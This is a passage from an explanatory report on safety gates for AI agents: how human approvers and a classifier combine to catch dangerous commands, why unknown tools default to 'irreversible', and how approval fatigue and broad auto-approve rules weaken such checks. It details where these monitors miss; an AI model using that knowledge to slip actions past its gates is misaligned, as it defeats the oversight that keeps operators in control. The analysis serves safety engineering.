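People refused 14.6 percent of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5.2 percent) that it allowed. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, although six refusals are too few to be sure. Adding these people as a second check would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110.

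Some rules for combining signals hold even when the signals aren't independent. If a gate stops an action whenever either of two checks flags it, the gate misses no more than the better check would alone. With miss rates of 10 and 5 percent, the combined miss rate is at most 5 percent. The false alarm rate is at most the sum of the two checks' false alarm rates. If the gate stops an action only when both checks flag it, the false alarm rate is at most the lower of the two, but the miss rate can be as high as their sum. This explains the trade-off between the two stages of Anthropic's classifier.

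With enough known outcomes, a company can instead train a small model on the signals' scores to learn how much each signal adds. With only 30 irreversible cases, the model could estimate two or three weights at best. Adding a signal that fails for different reasons is probably more useful. For example, a restore test on a scratch bucket doesn't depend on what anyone has written about versioning.

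### Should unknown actions count as irreversible?

The threshold formula supports the default in Waghmare and Sufi's classifier, which treats unrecognised tools as irreversible. With the figures used above and an attentive approver, asking is worthwhile if more than 2 percent of unknown actions are irreversible. Years of uneventful work with other tools don't show that the share is lower. An agent is also most likely to make a mistake with a new tool, which raises q and lowers the threshold further.

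The case against the default is that people get tired of being asked. If they notice only 5 percent of mistakes, asking is worthwhile only when more than 40 percent of unknown actions are irreversible. They may also switch the gate off. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically approved some shell commands, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

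The label "irreversible" also misleads if it is given without the reason for the score. The reader can't tell whether somebody has tried every way of restoring the data or nobody has looked. They may then refuse a harmless action or, as Lemkin could have done, give up too soon after a loss.

The gate can stay cautious without making the false claim if it stops the action but labels it "unknown". It can then run any available read-only checks before interrupting anyone. If the tool is likely to be used again, someone can test its undo function on a scratch object so that the gate doesn't have to ask about every later use. Tools that nobody can test this way, such as one that sends data to an outside company, should keep the strict default.
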